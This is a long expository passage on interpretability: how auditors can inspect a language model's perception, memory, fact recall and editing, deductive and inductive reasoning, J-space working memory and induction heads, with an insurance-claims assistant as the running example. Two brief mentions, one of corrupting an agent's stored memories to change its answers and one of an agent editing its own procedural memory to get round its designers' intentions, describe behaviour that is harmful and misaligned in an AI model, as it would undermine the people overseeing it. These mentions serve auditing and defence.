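To inspect the assistant's perception of damage, an auditor would need the image as the encoder received it, after any shrinking. She would also need pairs of photos that differ in one respect, such as the same box with and without the crushed corner, or the same lamp with and without its switch. She would have to take readings at the encoder's output, after the projector and at the words of the question, using probes for damage that has no one-word name. With a few hundred labelled pairs, she could estimate how often these readings miss each kind of damage.

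Interventions would show where an error arose. If the auditor replaces the image vectors for a crushed corner with those for an intact one and the assistant's description stays the same, the language model wasn't using them. If the description changes but the decision doesn't, the error arose at a later step. Errors in answers that depend on stored knowledge need a different check. *Too Late to Recall*, by Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, divides answering a question about a pictured thing into two steps, forming a representation of the thing and recalling facts about it. If the assistant can't give the value of a lamp from a photo but can when the auditor types the lamp's name, it had stored the fact but failed to recall it from the image.

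Submitting the paired photos takes access only to the outputs, but the readings and interventions need the weights and activations.

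## Memory

The price of the broken lamp could be in four places when the insurance assistant handles the claim. If the training data included a shop catalogue with the price, it may be in the model's weights. If the customer quoted it in her email, it is in the context. It may also be in the activations while the model works out the refund, and the insurer's database may list it. An observer needs a different method to inspect each place.

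In people, working memory keeps a few items available for some seconds, while episodic, semantic and procedural memory are long-term. These match the four places only loosely:

| Place | How long it lasts | Nearest human memory | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until further training | Semantic and procedural | Nothing that happens in use changes them |
| Context | Until the text drops out | Working | Huge, and word for word |
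| Activations in one pass | While the model computes one token | Working | No loop keeps them going |
| External stores | Until someone deletes them | Episodic and semantic | Other people can write to them |

A model's context, which engineers often call its working memory, is more like an open transcript. Dehaene and Naccache point out that attention can draw on all past tokens at once, even distant ones. They also conclude that a model has no episodic memory of its own, because a conversation does not change its long-term connections.

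The software caches the keys and values that each layer computes for earlier tokens, and new tokens attend to those, so the model doesn't have to process the whole transcript again for every new token. In a model with 80 layers that stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each per layer, the cache holds 163,840 numbers per token, or about 1.6 billion for a claim file of 10,000 tokens. Someone with the text and the weights could recompute the whole cache. Someone with only the text can see what information the model had available, but not how its layers processed it.

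*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticises the scheme by Sumers and colleagues for naming semantic and episodic memory as separate external stores without giving them different rules for updating or forgetting. A new policy should replace the 14-day limit in semantic memory, but an episodic record that a customer called on Monday stays true. The paper proposes letting records of events fade unless the agent turns them into a lasting pattern of behaviour. That might suit a personal assistant, but an auditor would object because the faded record may be the only evidence of why the agent acted.

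Procedural memory is the hardest to find. According to *Procedural Graphs* (2026), it is mostly implicit in the weights or scattered over prompt templates, skill libraries and scripts. The paper proposes storing it as an explicit graph of which action follows which state. That would be easier to read. But Sumers and colleagues warn that letting an agent write to its own procedural memory is much riskier than letting it record facts or events, because the agent can introduce bugs or get round its designers' intentions.

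### How a model recalls a fact

Nanda explains recall from the weights with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which a model completes with "basketball". Experiments on many sentences of this kind support four steps:

1. At the token "Jordan", the model combines "this token is Jordan" with "the previous token is Michael", so that the activation represents the person.
2. MLPs in the early and middle layers use this activation as a key and add what the weights associate with him, such as basketball and Chicago.
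3. Information about the relation, "plays the sport of", reaches the last token.
4. Attention heads in later layers read from "Jordan" and bring "basketball" to the last token.

The lookup in step 2 can't depend on the question, because the activation at "Jordan" depends only on the tokens up to that point. The model therefore retrieves several facts and selects from them afterwards.

The evidence for the lookup comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on each of 1,000 facts. The clean run used a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". In the last run they kept the noise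 but restored a single activation to its clean value. The effect of that activation is:

- effect = P(answer with noise, one activation restored) − P(answer with noise)

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Meng and colleagues recovered 8.7 of those points by restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the name. Restoring only what an MLP had added at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

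In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined the other steps in GPT-2 and GPT-J. They stopped the last token from attending to parts of the sentence, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the relation lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%, and blocking attention to the name lowered it by up to 60%. The relation mattered at earlier layers than the name, which is why step 3 comes before step 4.

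They also projected the activation at the end of the name onto the vocabulary. In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Cancelling the early MLPs cut this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, the output of attention in at least one layer had the model's answer as its top word. The same word had ranked about 1,000th on average at the name, so attention was selecting it from the information there, not just copying the most prominent item. In the remaining third of queries, the answer may have arrived by another route or in a form that this method did not detect.

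Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that the selection is less tidy than step 4 makes it sound. Some heads read mainly from the name and push for facts about Jordan. Others read mainly from the relation and push for sports in general, whoever the sentence is about. A third group does both, and MLPs also promote many answers of the right type. The model adds up all of these contributions. With invented scores, and only two of the heads, the sum might look like this:

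| | basketball | NBA | tennis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head that reads "Jordan" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Head that reads "plays the sport of" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Neither head's output identifies the answer alone, but their combined output does. The heads that read the name extract facts regardless of the question, so one of them still extracts "basketball" when the question is about Jordan's country. An observer who finds a fact being passed toward the output therefore can't assume that the answer depends on it.

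All this work used small models and facts with one-word answers that the model got right. Chughtai and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b and saw similar mechanisms in several other models, but their preliminary results suggest that the heads that read the relation depend more on the subject in larger models. The account is probably right in outline for current models, but I don't expect the details to hold.

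### Editing a fact, and what an edit proves

If the MLPs store facts, changing an MLP should change a fact. Meng and colleagues treated the second matrix W of one MLP as a table that turns a key k into a value v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they took as the key k* the MLP's average internal activation at the end of "Space Needle", over 50 short random openings. They then searched for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" while leaving its predictions after "Space Needle is a" nearly unchanged. Finally, they replaced W with the matrix that returns v* for k* and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible:

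- W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and Λ is proportional to v* − Wk*, the difference between the desired value and the one W currently returns for k*.

On a test of 10,000 facts, the method (called ROME) raised accuracy on the edited statements from 22.2% to 99.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so high accuracy on this test is weak evidence of where a fact is stored. Meng and colleagues rely more on a harder test with false statements, where ROME's edits carried over to rephrased prompts without altering facts about other subjects, while the competing methods achieved only one of the two.

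In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues object that a successful edit at the place causal tracing picks out doesn't show that the edit had to be there, that it was the best place, or that edits work better where tracing finds a stronger effect. They changed facts by editing layers other than the ones tracing suggested, and where tracing located a fact did not predict where editing worked best. This makes sense because tracing tests which activations carry the fact in a normal run, whereas editing only requires finding weights that can override it.

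The objection matters to anyone who asks a developer to delete something, such as a customer's address. A model that stops giving the address after an edit may still store it elsewhere in its weights. Geva and colleagues found that, for about 30% of the answers that attention extracted in GPT-2, the weights of some attention head also linked the subject to the answer, and these links were spread over 150 heads. An observer can often read a fact as the model recalls it and show that it affects the output, but has no good way to establish that a fact is absent from the weights.

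### From an output back to the training text

A different approach is to trace where the model could have learned something. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that searches trillions of training tokens for passages matching a model's output. Its index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so the tool can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. Each comparison halves the remaining range, so finding a phrase among a trillion positions takes about 40 comparisons.

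The index finds only exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, each new name broke the match into short pieces that many files share, and the true source no longer ranked first. On a measure that gives 1 when the right source ranks first and 1/2 when it ranks second, the tool scored about 0.30 to 0.45 lower than a rival method.

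Even an exact match in the training data shows only that the model could have learned the fact there. If a catalogue page lists the lamp's price, the model may still have learned the price from another page or guessed it from similar lamps. To show that the page mattered, someone would have to retrain the model without it, which is usually too expensive. Searching for matches also requires access to the training data, which most developers do not release.

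Some designers now give models a separate place for stored knowledge. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes Engram, a module from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that looks up learned vectors in a large table. In the larger of its two versions, the table holds 18.5 billion of the model's 39.5 billion parameters. An observer could record which entries the model retrieves for a given text and test an entry by removing it. Neither is possible when a fact is spread over ordinary layers. But the entries are vectors, not sentences, so the observer would still need a lens or a probe to interpret them. The rest of the network can also store facts, so an empty entry wouldn't prove that the model lacks a fact.

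### The J-space as working memory

Nanda considers *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* strong evidence that a model has a "working memory" for intermediate results during a single pass, and regards the J-space as a rough map of that memory. The map shows which results the model is keeping but not how it computed them.

Gurnee and colleagues measured the capacity of the J-space by reconstructing activations from J-lens vectors. They added vectors until another one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. In the middle band of layers, the median was about 25 vectors, and the usual limit on the J-space is based on this result.

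An experiment with lists of 80 words showed that 25 vectors do not amount to 25 separate thoughts. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words the model had read appeared in the lens at any comma, counting all the layers of the middle band. A single layer held one or two. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including animals the model hadn't reached yet. After "shark" alone, the lens listed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". Once the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

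Dehaene and Naccache had thought 25 items too many compared with the three or four usually estimated for people. They take these results to mean that the J-space holds a small number of coherent ideas. The neighbours make the lens harder for an auditor to interpret. If "flood" appears in the lens while the assistant reads about a wet parcel, the auditor can't conclude that the customer mentioned a flood or that the model believes there was one.

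A model can also keep something in the J-space that is unrelated to what it is writing, as in the earlier example of citrus fruit. Gurnee and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence about the crooked painting. Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, some layers later, "seven", although the model wrote neither. Over many trials, the content appeared often when they told the model to think about it, sometimes when they told it to ignore it, and almost never when they gave no instruction. "Don't think about" suppressed it less well than "ignore". Nanda was surprised that such instructions work at all and has no good explanation of how they do.

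The model may be fetching the fruit or the sum again at every token rather than holding it, since the instruction stays in the context, where attention can reach it. Huginn similarly recomputed its answers from its input. The broadcast heads are one possible carrier of this information. When Gurnee and colleagues switched them off, 67% of the top 25 words in the lens remained in the most affected layers, compared with 86% when random heads were off. A test prompted by Dehaene and Naccache used sequences where "violin" at the start always means "river" at the end. Removing J-space content hurt the model's prediction when other words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent. This preliminary result suggests that the J-space may help to bridge a delay.

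Working memory is useful because many processes can draw on the same item. To test whether they do, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the J-lens vector for one country with that of another, such as France with China, and made the same swap in prompts that asked for the country's capital, language or continent. If every process uses the same item, all the answers should change to China's. They also tested months, animals and number words. Across the four categories, with four questions each and twelve swaps per question, they ran 192 trials. The answer that fitted the new item ranked first in 76 of them (40%), and in 101 (53%) when they doubled the strength of the swap.

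The swap failed about half the time even at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original item was only weakly present in the lens. Countries were the most strongly present and swapped most reliably, while number words swapped least reliably. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it keeps them in that space in a form that the vectors for number words don't capture. A better lens would help an auditor only in the second case. A failed swap therefore shows little about whether the model used an item from its working memory, though a successful one is good evidence that it did.

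### Notes that an agent writes and reads

External stores look like the easy case, because their contents are usually plain text. They also have a real advantage over weights. As *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) stresses, a store changes what an agent does only through explicit reading and writing, without any change to the model. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) writes this in two steps, where M is the whole store, o is what the agent currently observes and m is what it retrieves:

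- m = Retrieve(M, o)
- action ~ π(action | instructions, o, m)

In the second line, the model draws its action from a probability distribution that depends on m, not directly on M. An auditor who reads all 5,000 notes about the insurer's customers has read M. If the search returned three of them, the other 4,997 had no direct effect on this decision, and she can't tell which three it returned unless the software logged the search.

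The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists what such a log should contain: the query, the retrieved items, their original sources, why the search selected them as relevant, whether they were still valid, and which later claims, tool calls and actions they influenced. The last item is much harder to record than the others, because software can automatically log that a note entered the context, but whether the model used the note is a causal question.

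*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) tests retrieval and use separately. For retrieval, a language model judges whether each retrieved entry could help produce the correct answer. For use, the agent answers the same question with and without memory, and a judge compares both answers with the correct one. If a retrieved entry was relevant but the two answers are the same, the agent probably found the information but didn't use it.

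This is a sensible design, with two weaknesses for an auditor. The prompt without memory also tells the model that it has no conversation history and may decline to answer, so the two runs differ in more than the notes. And removing all three notes at once can't show which one made the difference. She would do better to keep the instructions the same and delete or rewrite one note at a time, with a change to an irrelevant note as a control. If two notes have the same content, though, the model could still use one when the other is deleted, so deleting either would appear to have no effect. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) also proposes identifying how useful a memory is by intervening on retrieval.

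Agents also condense their past runs into general lessons, and a lesson can be wrong or too broad. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) links lessons to the runs behind them so that an agent can open the originals, and reports that this reduces the harm that memory does to performance. To find out what the opened runs contributed, the study classifies their effect on the agent's next actions:

| Effect | Invented example for the insurance assistant |
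|---|---|
| Revises a lesson | "Crushed corners mean a fall" turns out to apply to only one depot |
| Refines a lesson | The run shows which photo to ask for, which the lesson left open |
| Adds a new fact | The run contains a step that no lesson covers |
| Confirms the plan | The agent says that the run agrees with what it already meant to do |

The classification counts information from an old run as used if the agent says it came from that run, or if the agent acts on something that only that run could have supplied. Acting on the information is far better evidence, because an agent that says an old run confirmed its plan might have done the same thing without opening it. Only a rerun without access to the old run could show whether it would have.

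An observer also has to know who wrote each entry in an agent's memory. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that answers multiple-choice questions with the help of stored earlier interactions. Corrupting those interactions changed the agent's answers significantly, even though the questions had not been tampered with. An auditor who checked only the current question would miss the corruption.

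This can happen without an attack. The agent in that study can save its own answers and retrieve them later, so it may treat an earlier mistake as evidence. If the insurance assistant once misread a photo and noted "customer sent an undamaged box", it would find that note in the customer's file on its next run, and the note would look just like one from a human adjuster. If the note also gave its author, its date and the photo it came from, an auditor or the assistant itself could check it against the photo.

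## Deductive reasoning

The insurance assistant reasons deductively when it applies the 14-day rule to transit damage reported on day nine. Its inference that the policy covers the damage is valid because the conclusion must be true if all the premises are true.

Validity doesn't require true premises. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give a valid syllogism (an argument with two premises about categories) whose conclusion is false:

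- All mammals walk.
- Whales are mammals.
- Therefore whales walk.

The argument "All mammals walk, whales are mammals, therefore whales walk" is valid, but its first premise is false. An invalid argument can have a true conclusion. "All flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers" is invalid because it has the same form as "All insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, therefore mice are insects", which has true premises and a false conclusion.

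A valid conclusion is not evidence of a deductive process. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Adaptivity*, call a process deductive if every step follows from the input and the earlier steps, and the answer follows from all of them together. With x for the input, r₁ to r_K for the steps, y for the answer and ⊨ for "entails", this gives two conditions:

- x, r₁, …, r_(k−1) ⊨ r_k for every step k
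- x, r₁, …, r_K ⊨ y

The assistant could conclude that the policy covers the lamp without taking any such steps. It might recall a similar claim from its training data, or the conclusion might simply sound right.

### Belief bias

People tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions and reject valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. Psychologists call this belief bias, and many language models have it too. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, half with invented words such as "blargs". Twelve models did better when logic and believability agreed than when they conflicted, and the average difference across all 14 was 10.8 percentage points. In the four best models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference was less than two points. These models date from 2025, and the best already had little room to improve on arguments this short.

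The figures for the weaker models are less reliable. The test counted invented words as unbelievable, so most of the cases where logic and believability agreed were invalid, and most where they conflicted were valid. A model that answered "invalid" every time, regardless of content, would show a bias of about 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B, which had the largest measured bias (47 points), answered "valid" for only 16% of the valid syllogisms, so much of its score probably reflects a general tendency to answer "invalid".

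Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, avoid this problem by comparing valid syllogisms only with other valid ones, and invalid with invalid. When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer without writing out any reasoning, its accuracy was:

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid | 68% | 98% |

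The content effect is the average of the two differences, 39 and 31 points, which gives 0.35. On this scale, 0 means plausibility has no influence and 1 means it determines every answer. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the effect fell to 0.10. In Qwen3-14B, it fell from 0.21 to almost zero.

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a less encouraging finding, that written reasoning often has the same bias as direct answers. In such cases, the model writes something that looks like logic but justifies the believable answer. Both findings can be true, because written reasoning may prevent many errors while making the remaining ones look better argued.

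### Validity and plausibility inside a model

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias in the model's activations. To find a direction for validity, they averaged the activations at the last token before the answer for syllogisms the model classified as valid, and subtracted the average for those it classified as invalid. They derived a direction for plausibility in the same way, from single statements the model classified as true or false.

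The two directions were similar, scoring between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two main models on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The directions for two unrelated yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a request is harmless, scored between −0.17 and 0.13 against the validity direction. Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction in late layers also reversed many judgments of validity. A probe for validity might therefore partly detect plausibility, so an auditor should test it on arguments where the two conflict.

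The researchers then tried to separate the two judgments by adding the difference between the average activations for the two tasks. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.35 to 0.07, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made about as many mistakes as before, but they no longer depended much on plausibility. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose by ten percentage points.

Overlapping directions can't be the whole explanation, because written reasoning reduced the bias without making the directions any less similar. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that the bias may also come from additional attention heads, which bring beliefs about the world into the circuit that handles the syllogism.

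### Tracing a deduction through four models

Content has no influence if the premises are only letters. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used prompts such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where ¬ means "not". The model had to answer immediately. In this example, C is true because B is false, which makes ¬B true. The prompts covered 11 rules for combining statements, and about half of them required an intermediate value. They tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, where the last number gives the size in billions of weights.

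Chen and colleagues tested at which layers each part of the prompt matters by replacing that part's activations with an average, which removes its specific information. The facts mattered mostly in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts, so it doesn't just follow the order of the prompt. The result for the question is the least informative, because the model produces its answer at the question's last token, so late changes there are bound to matter.

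Chen and colleagues used activation patching for a finer analysis, comparing prompts that differed in one truth value and had opposite answers. Most of the effect was at the tokens that end each part of the prompt: the truth value, the last token of the expression and the last token of the question. The truth values still had some effect in late layers, and this effect tended to be larger for rules that were harder for the models. The models apparently use the premises again when a problem is difficult.

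Three kinds of attention heads seem to do this work. Some mark the boundaries between parts of the prompt, some gather information at the end of a part, and some fetch truth values. In Qwen3-14B, disabling 64 of the heads that fetch truth values reduced the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.74, while disabling 64 heads outside the three groups made almost no difference. The results were less clear in the other model families. The three groups were hard to tell apart in Llama, and disabling random heads also did a lot of damage in Mistral.

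The analysis covers only pairs of prompts where the model answered both correctly. These made up about 75% of the pairs for the Qwen models when the facts came first, but only 35% to 40% for Llama and Mistral. Random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time, so some of the pairs Llama and Mistral got right may have been lucky guesses.

The study also does not explain the deductive step from "B is false" to "¬B is true". Chen and colleagues can follow the premises through the network and identify the layers at which the MLPs matter, but they cannot tell whether the MLPs apply a logical rule or do something else.

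### A model small enough to read

Maltoni and Ferrara, in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, could follow the whole inference because they trained a tiny model from scratch. It has two layers, one attention head in each and no MLPs. A prompt gives five rules and asks whether another follows from them:

- K→F, C→D, B→C, A→B, D→E. Does A→E follow?

Maltoni and Ferrara trained the model to write out the chain before answering: A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E, yes. There are about 469 billion possible problems. The model trained on 3,072 of them and solved nearly all the new ones, although only about a fifth of the training runs succeeded within 250 passes through the data. It works in three steps:

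1. To complete a rule that begins with A, the head in the second layer finds the given rule that begins with A and copies the letter after the arrow, B.
2. To continue the chain, it looks for a given rule that begins with B.
3. To decide, it checks whether the last letter of the question, E, appears after an arrow in the chain it has written.

The first two steps rely on a common mechanism called an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of a token and copies what came next. On average, more than 99% of the relevant attention went to the expected token. Maltoni and Ferrara observed the model without intervening on it, but with just two heads there are few other routes the information could take.

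Models that had to answer yes or no without writing the chain did much worse. Even with six layers and 150,000 training examples, they memorised the examples and scored close to chance on new ones. In an earlier version of the experiment, a small model succeeded without the chain, but only because the problems with the answer "no" contained one extra letter. It had learned to count the different letters instead of deducing the answer. An auditor who saw only its outputs could have caught this by adding an irrelevant rule with a new letter to a problem whose answer was "yes".

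A network can also carry out a chain of steps without writing them down. In another task, a six-layer model had to give the path from the top of a branching tree to a particular endpoint. Choosing the right first branch requires knowing where each one leads, so the model traces the path backwards from the endpoint, about one level per layer, before writing anything. When the path has more steps than the model has layers, it seems to work out several sections in parallel and join them. It got 99.9% of the paths right, compared with 54% for a two-layer model without MLPs. The two-layer model reached 99.7% when the task was to write the path backwards, because it could work out one step at a time and read its own output.

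### Hidden steps in Claude

Small models show what a transformer can do, but large ones may do it differently. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests for hidden steps in Claude with prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer, the model has to recall from its weights that spiders spin webs and that spiders have eight legs, then combine the two facts, which is a deduction.

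The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this kind of swap on 50 two-hop prompts, where reaching the answer requires an unstated intermediate fact. The answer changed to fit the new fact in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

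A less interesting explanation is that the vector for "spider" might already contain some of the direction for "8", because spiders and the number eight often occur together in text. Swapping in "ant" would then also add some of the direction for "6", and the model might never take a step from animal to number.

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate fact or the answer at different depths. If swapping the intermediate fact worked because the "spider" vector also contained the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the swap of the intermediate fact took effect about 17% earlier, which is evidence against that explanation. However, the comparison covers only successful swaps, and Nanda's team did not find this order in Qwen.

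Another experiment reduced the chance that the swapped vector contained the final answer. For each intermediate fact, such as China, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations from prompts that hinted at it in different ways and asked different questions about it. Averaging should largely remove the answer to any one question. They then swapped these averaged vectors in 90 two-hop prompts. Swapping the part in the J-space changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the rest of the vector. The 28% fell to 6% when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

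Arithmetic can require a longer chain of steps. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The intermediate results are 21 and 42, and all three numbers began to rise in the lens's ranking at about the same depth. They separated about 71% of the way through the network. 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues report that they confirmed this order with activation patching.

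Someone with access to a model's weights can therefore read some of its deductive steps and show that they affect the answer. Estimating how many steps this reading misses is harder, because failed swaps are ambiguous.

### Checking the proof instead of the model

For many purposes, nobody needs to read these steps. Deduction requires less internal inspection than any other cognitive function because a program can check a formal proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. Lean is a programming language and proof checker used for this. The insurance argument could look like this in Lean, with the parts after the colons saying what each name stands for:

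- policy : transit → days ≤ 14 → covered
- t : transit
- d : days ≤ 14
- policy t d : covered

The last line is the proof, which applies the policy to the two facts. If the assistant left out d, Lean would reject the proof that the policy covers the claim. An auditor needs only the output to check the proof, whether the assistant reasoned carefully, copied it or guessed it. No such check is possible for the guess that a fall broke the lamp, because the crushed corner doesn't guarantee that it did.

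However, Lean does not check whether the premises are true. It accepts t, the statement that the damage happened in transit, because the assistant supplied it, so the proof is valid even if the assistant misread the photo. A valid proof also doesn't show why the assistant made its decision, since the assistant could have decided on other grounds and written the proof afterwards.

Someone also has to translate the policy into formal language, and Lean can't check whether the translation matches what the insurer meant. For example, the 14 days might begin on the day of delivery or the day after.

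A 2026 competition at SemEval, a series of workshops on evaluating language software, showed how much depends on translating arguments into logical form. Systems had to judge whether syllogisms were valid, regardless of their content. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model and pattern matching to extract each argument's form, then looked it up in a table of the 24 classically valid forms. They got a perfect score on the main task, which was to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system in which Qwen 3 4B translates the argument into formulas and a theorem prover checks its validity. The model translated better when it wrote the formulas in LaTeX, a notation common in its training data, than in the prover's own syntax.

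A translation into logic can go wrong even when every word seems clear. Bertolazzi and colleagues count this argument as valid: "All labradors are canines, all labradors are dogs, therefore some dogs are canines." In modern logic, "all labradors are canines" is true even if there are no labradors, so the premises don't guarantee that any dogs are canines. A prover will therefore reject the argument unless the translation adds that labradors exist, and either verdict is correct for the translation it was given.

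The same division of labour applies to research mathematics. If a model writes a manuscript with a Lean proof, outsiders can check the proof in Lean without access to the model. They then have to check that the formal statement and its definitions match the theorem in the manuscript, which is usually much less work than checking the whole argument. Without a formal proof, mathematicians have to check the argument themselves.

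## Inductive reasoning

Lean can reject a faulty proof because the premises of a valid deduction guarantee its conclusion, but in induction the observed cases never guarantee the rule inferred from them. Someone who reads 2, 4, 8 may infer that each number is double the one before and expect 16 next. Someone else may infer that the gaps between the numbers grow by two each time and expect 14. The formulas 2ⁿ and n² − n + 2 both give 2, 4 and 8 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and so do infinitely many others. More numbers would rule out some of these formulas but always leave infinitely many. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and it is why Tang and Kejriwal (2024), in *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, say that inductive conclusions need a probabilistic reading.

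Since fit alone can't single out a rule, most definitions add a preference for simplicity. Wu and colleagues define induction as a process that finds:

- h* = the rule h with the lowest C(h), among all rules in H for which h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i

H is the set of rules under consideration, each pair xᵢ, yᵢ is an observed case, and C measures complexity. If C(h) is −log p(h), where p(h) is the rule's probability before anyone has seen the cases, then the "simplest" rule is the one that was most probable at the start. Suppose the doubling rule had a starting probability of 1% and the growing-gaps rule 0.1%. Both fit the three numbers perfectly, so doubling is still ten times as probable afterwards, and the preference for 16 over 14 comes entirely from the starting probabilities.

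This definition is an ideal. It requires a perfect fit, but in the insurer's files most but not all of the boxes with a crushed corner had fallen. How simple a rule is depends on the language it is written in. Wu and colleagues also cite evidence that language models don't always choose the simplest rule. So an observer who knows every case a model has seen still can't deduce which rule it chose.

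### Learning in training and in context

Training is induction on a very large scale, from the training text to new text. A model can also pick up a pattern from its context without any change to its weights. For example, if the insurer puts five settled claims in the prompt, the assistant can follow their pattern to handle a sixth, but it loses the pattern when those five drop out of the context. Researchers call this in-context learning, or few-shot learning when the prompt contains a few worked examples.

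In-context learning is much easier to investigate than learning during training, because an auditor can read the five claims, change one and rerun the assistant without retraining it. But the two kinds of learning are hard to separate completely, since the model may be using the five claims only to select a rule it already learned in training.

### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-known mechanism for in-context learning. After [A][B] … [A], an induction head makes [B] more likely. The name is misleading, since the induction heads in Maltoni and Ferrara's tiny model carried out a deduction by chaining rules together.

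Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how two heads in different layers produce this behaviour. Suppose a text contains "Brno lamp" and later "Brno" again:

1. In an earlier layer, a head at each token attends to the token just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The activation at "lamp" now also contains the information "the previous token was Brno".
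2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query at the second "Brno" that matches any position where the previous token was "Brno". It therefore attends to "lamp".
3. The head copies "lamp" to the current position, which raises the score of "lamp" as the next token.

A model with a single layer can't do this, because the induction head uses the output of a head in an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running a model on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's score. The model can't have memorised a random sequence, so the procedure must work for any A and B.

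Olsson and colleagues chose the name "induction head" by analogy, since someone who has seen B follow A may expect it to do so again. But training has given the head one procedure, "repeat what came next last time", which it applies to every text, with no selection between rival rules. This procedure can't complete a prompt such as "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", because "Peru" hasn't occurred before and the answer, "Lima", appears nowhere in the prompt.

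Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads also complete patterns that only resemble earlier ones, and that this might account for most in-context learning. They studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Their evidence was causal for small models but only correlational for large ones.

### Function vectors

A function vector is a better candidate for a rule inferred from examples. It represents a task, such as "give the capital", and makes a model perform that task when researchers add it to the model's activations. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*.

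To find the heads that carry a task, researchers first average each head's output over many prompts with correct examples. They then shuffle the answers, so that France goes with Tokyo and Japan with Paris, and the examples no longer show the task. Finally, they replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts:

- head's score = P(right answer | shuffled examples, head's output replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled examples)

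The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, added such vectors to the activations about a third of the way through each of twelve models. In most of the models, this restored most of the accuracy lost when the answers were shuffled.

Todd and colleagues found that the high-scoring heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would, but that some of them don't behave like induction heads on random repeated text. To find out which kind matters more, Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven of the twelve models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But a typical function-vector head still had a higher induction score than 90%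 to 95% of all heads, so disabling one group without accounting for the other would mix their effects.

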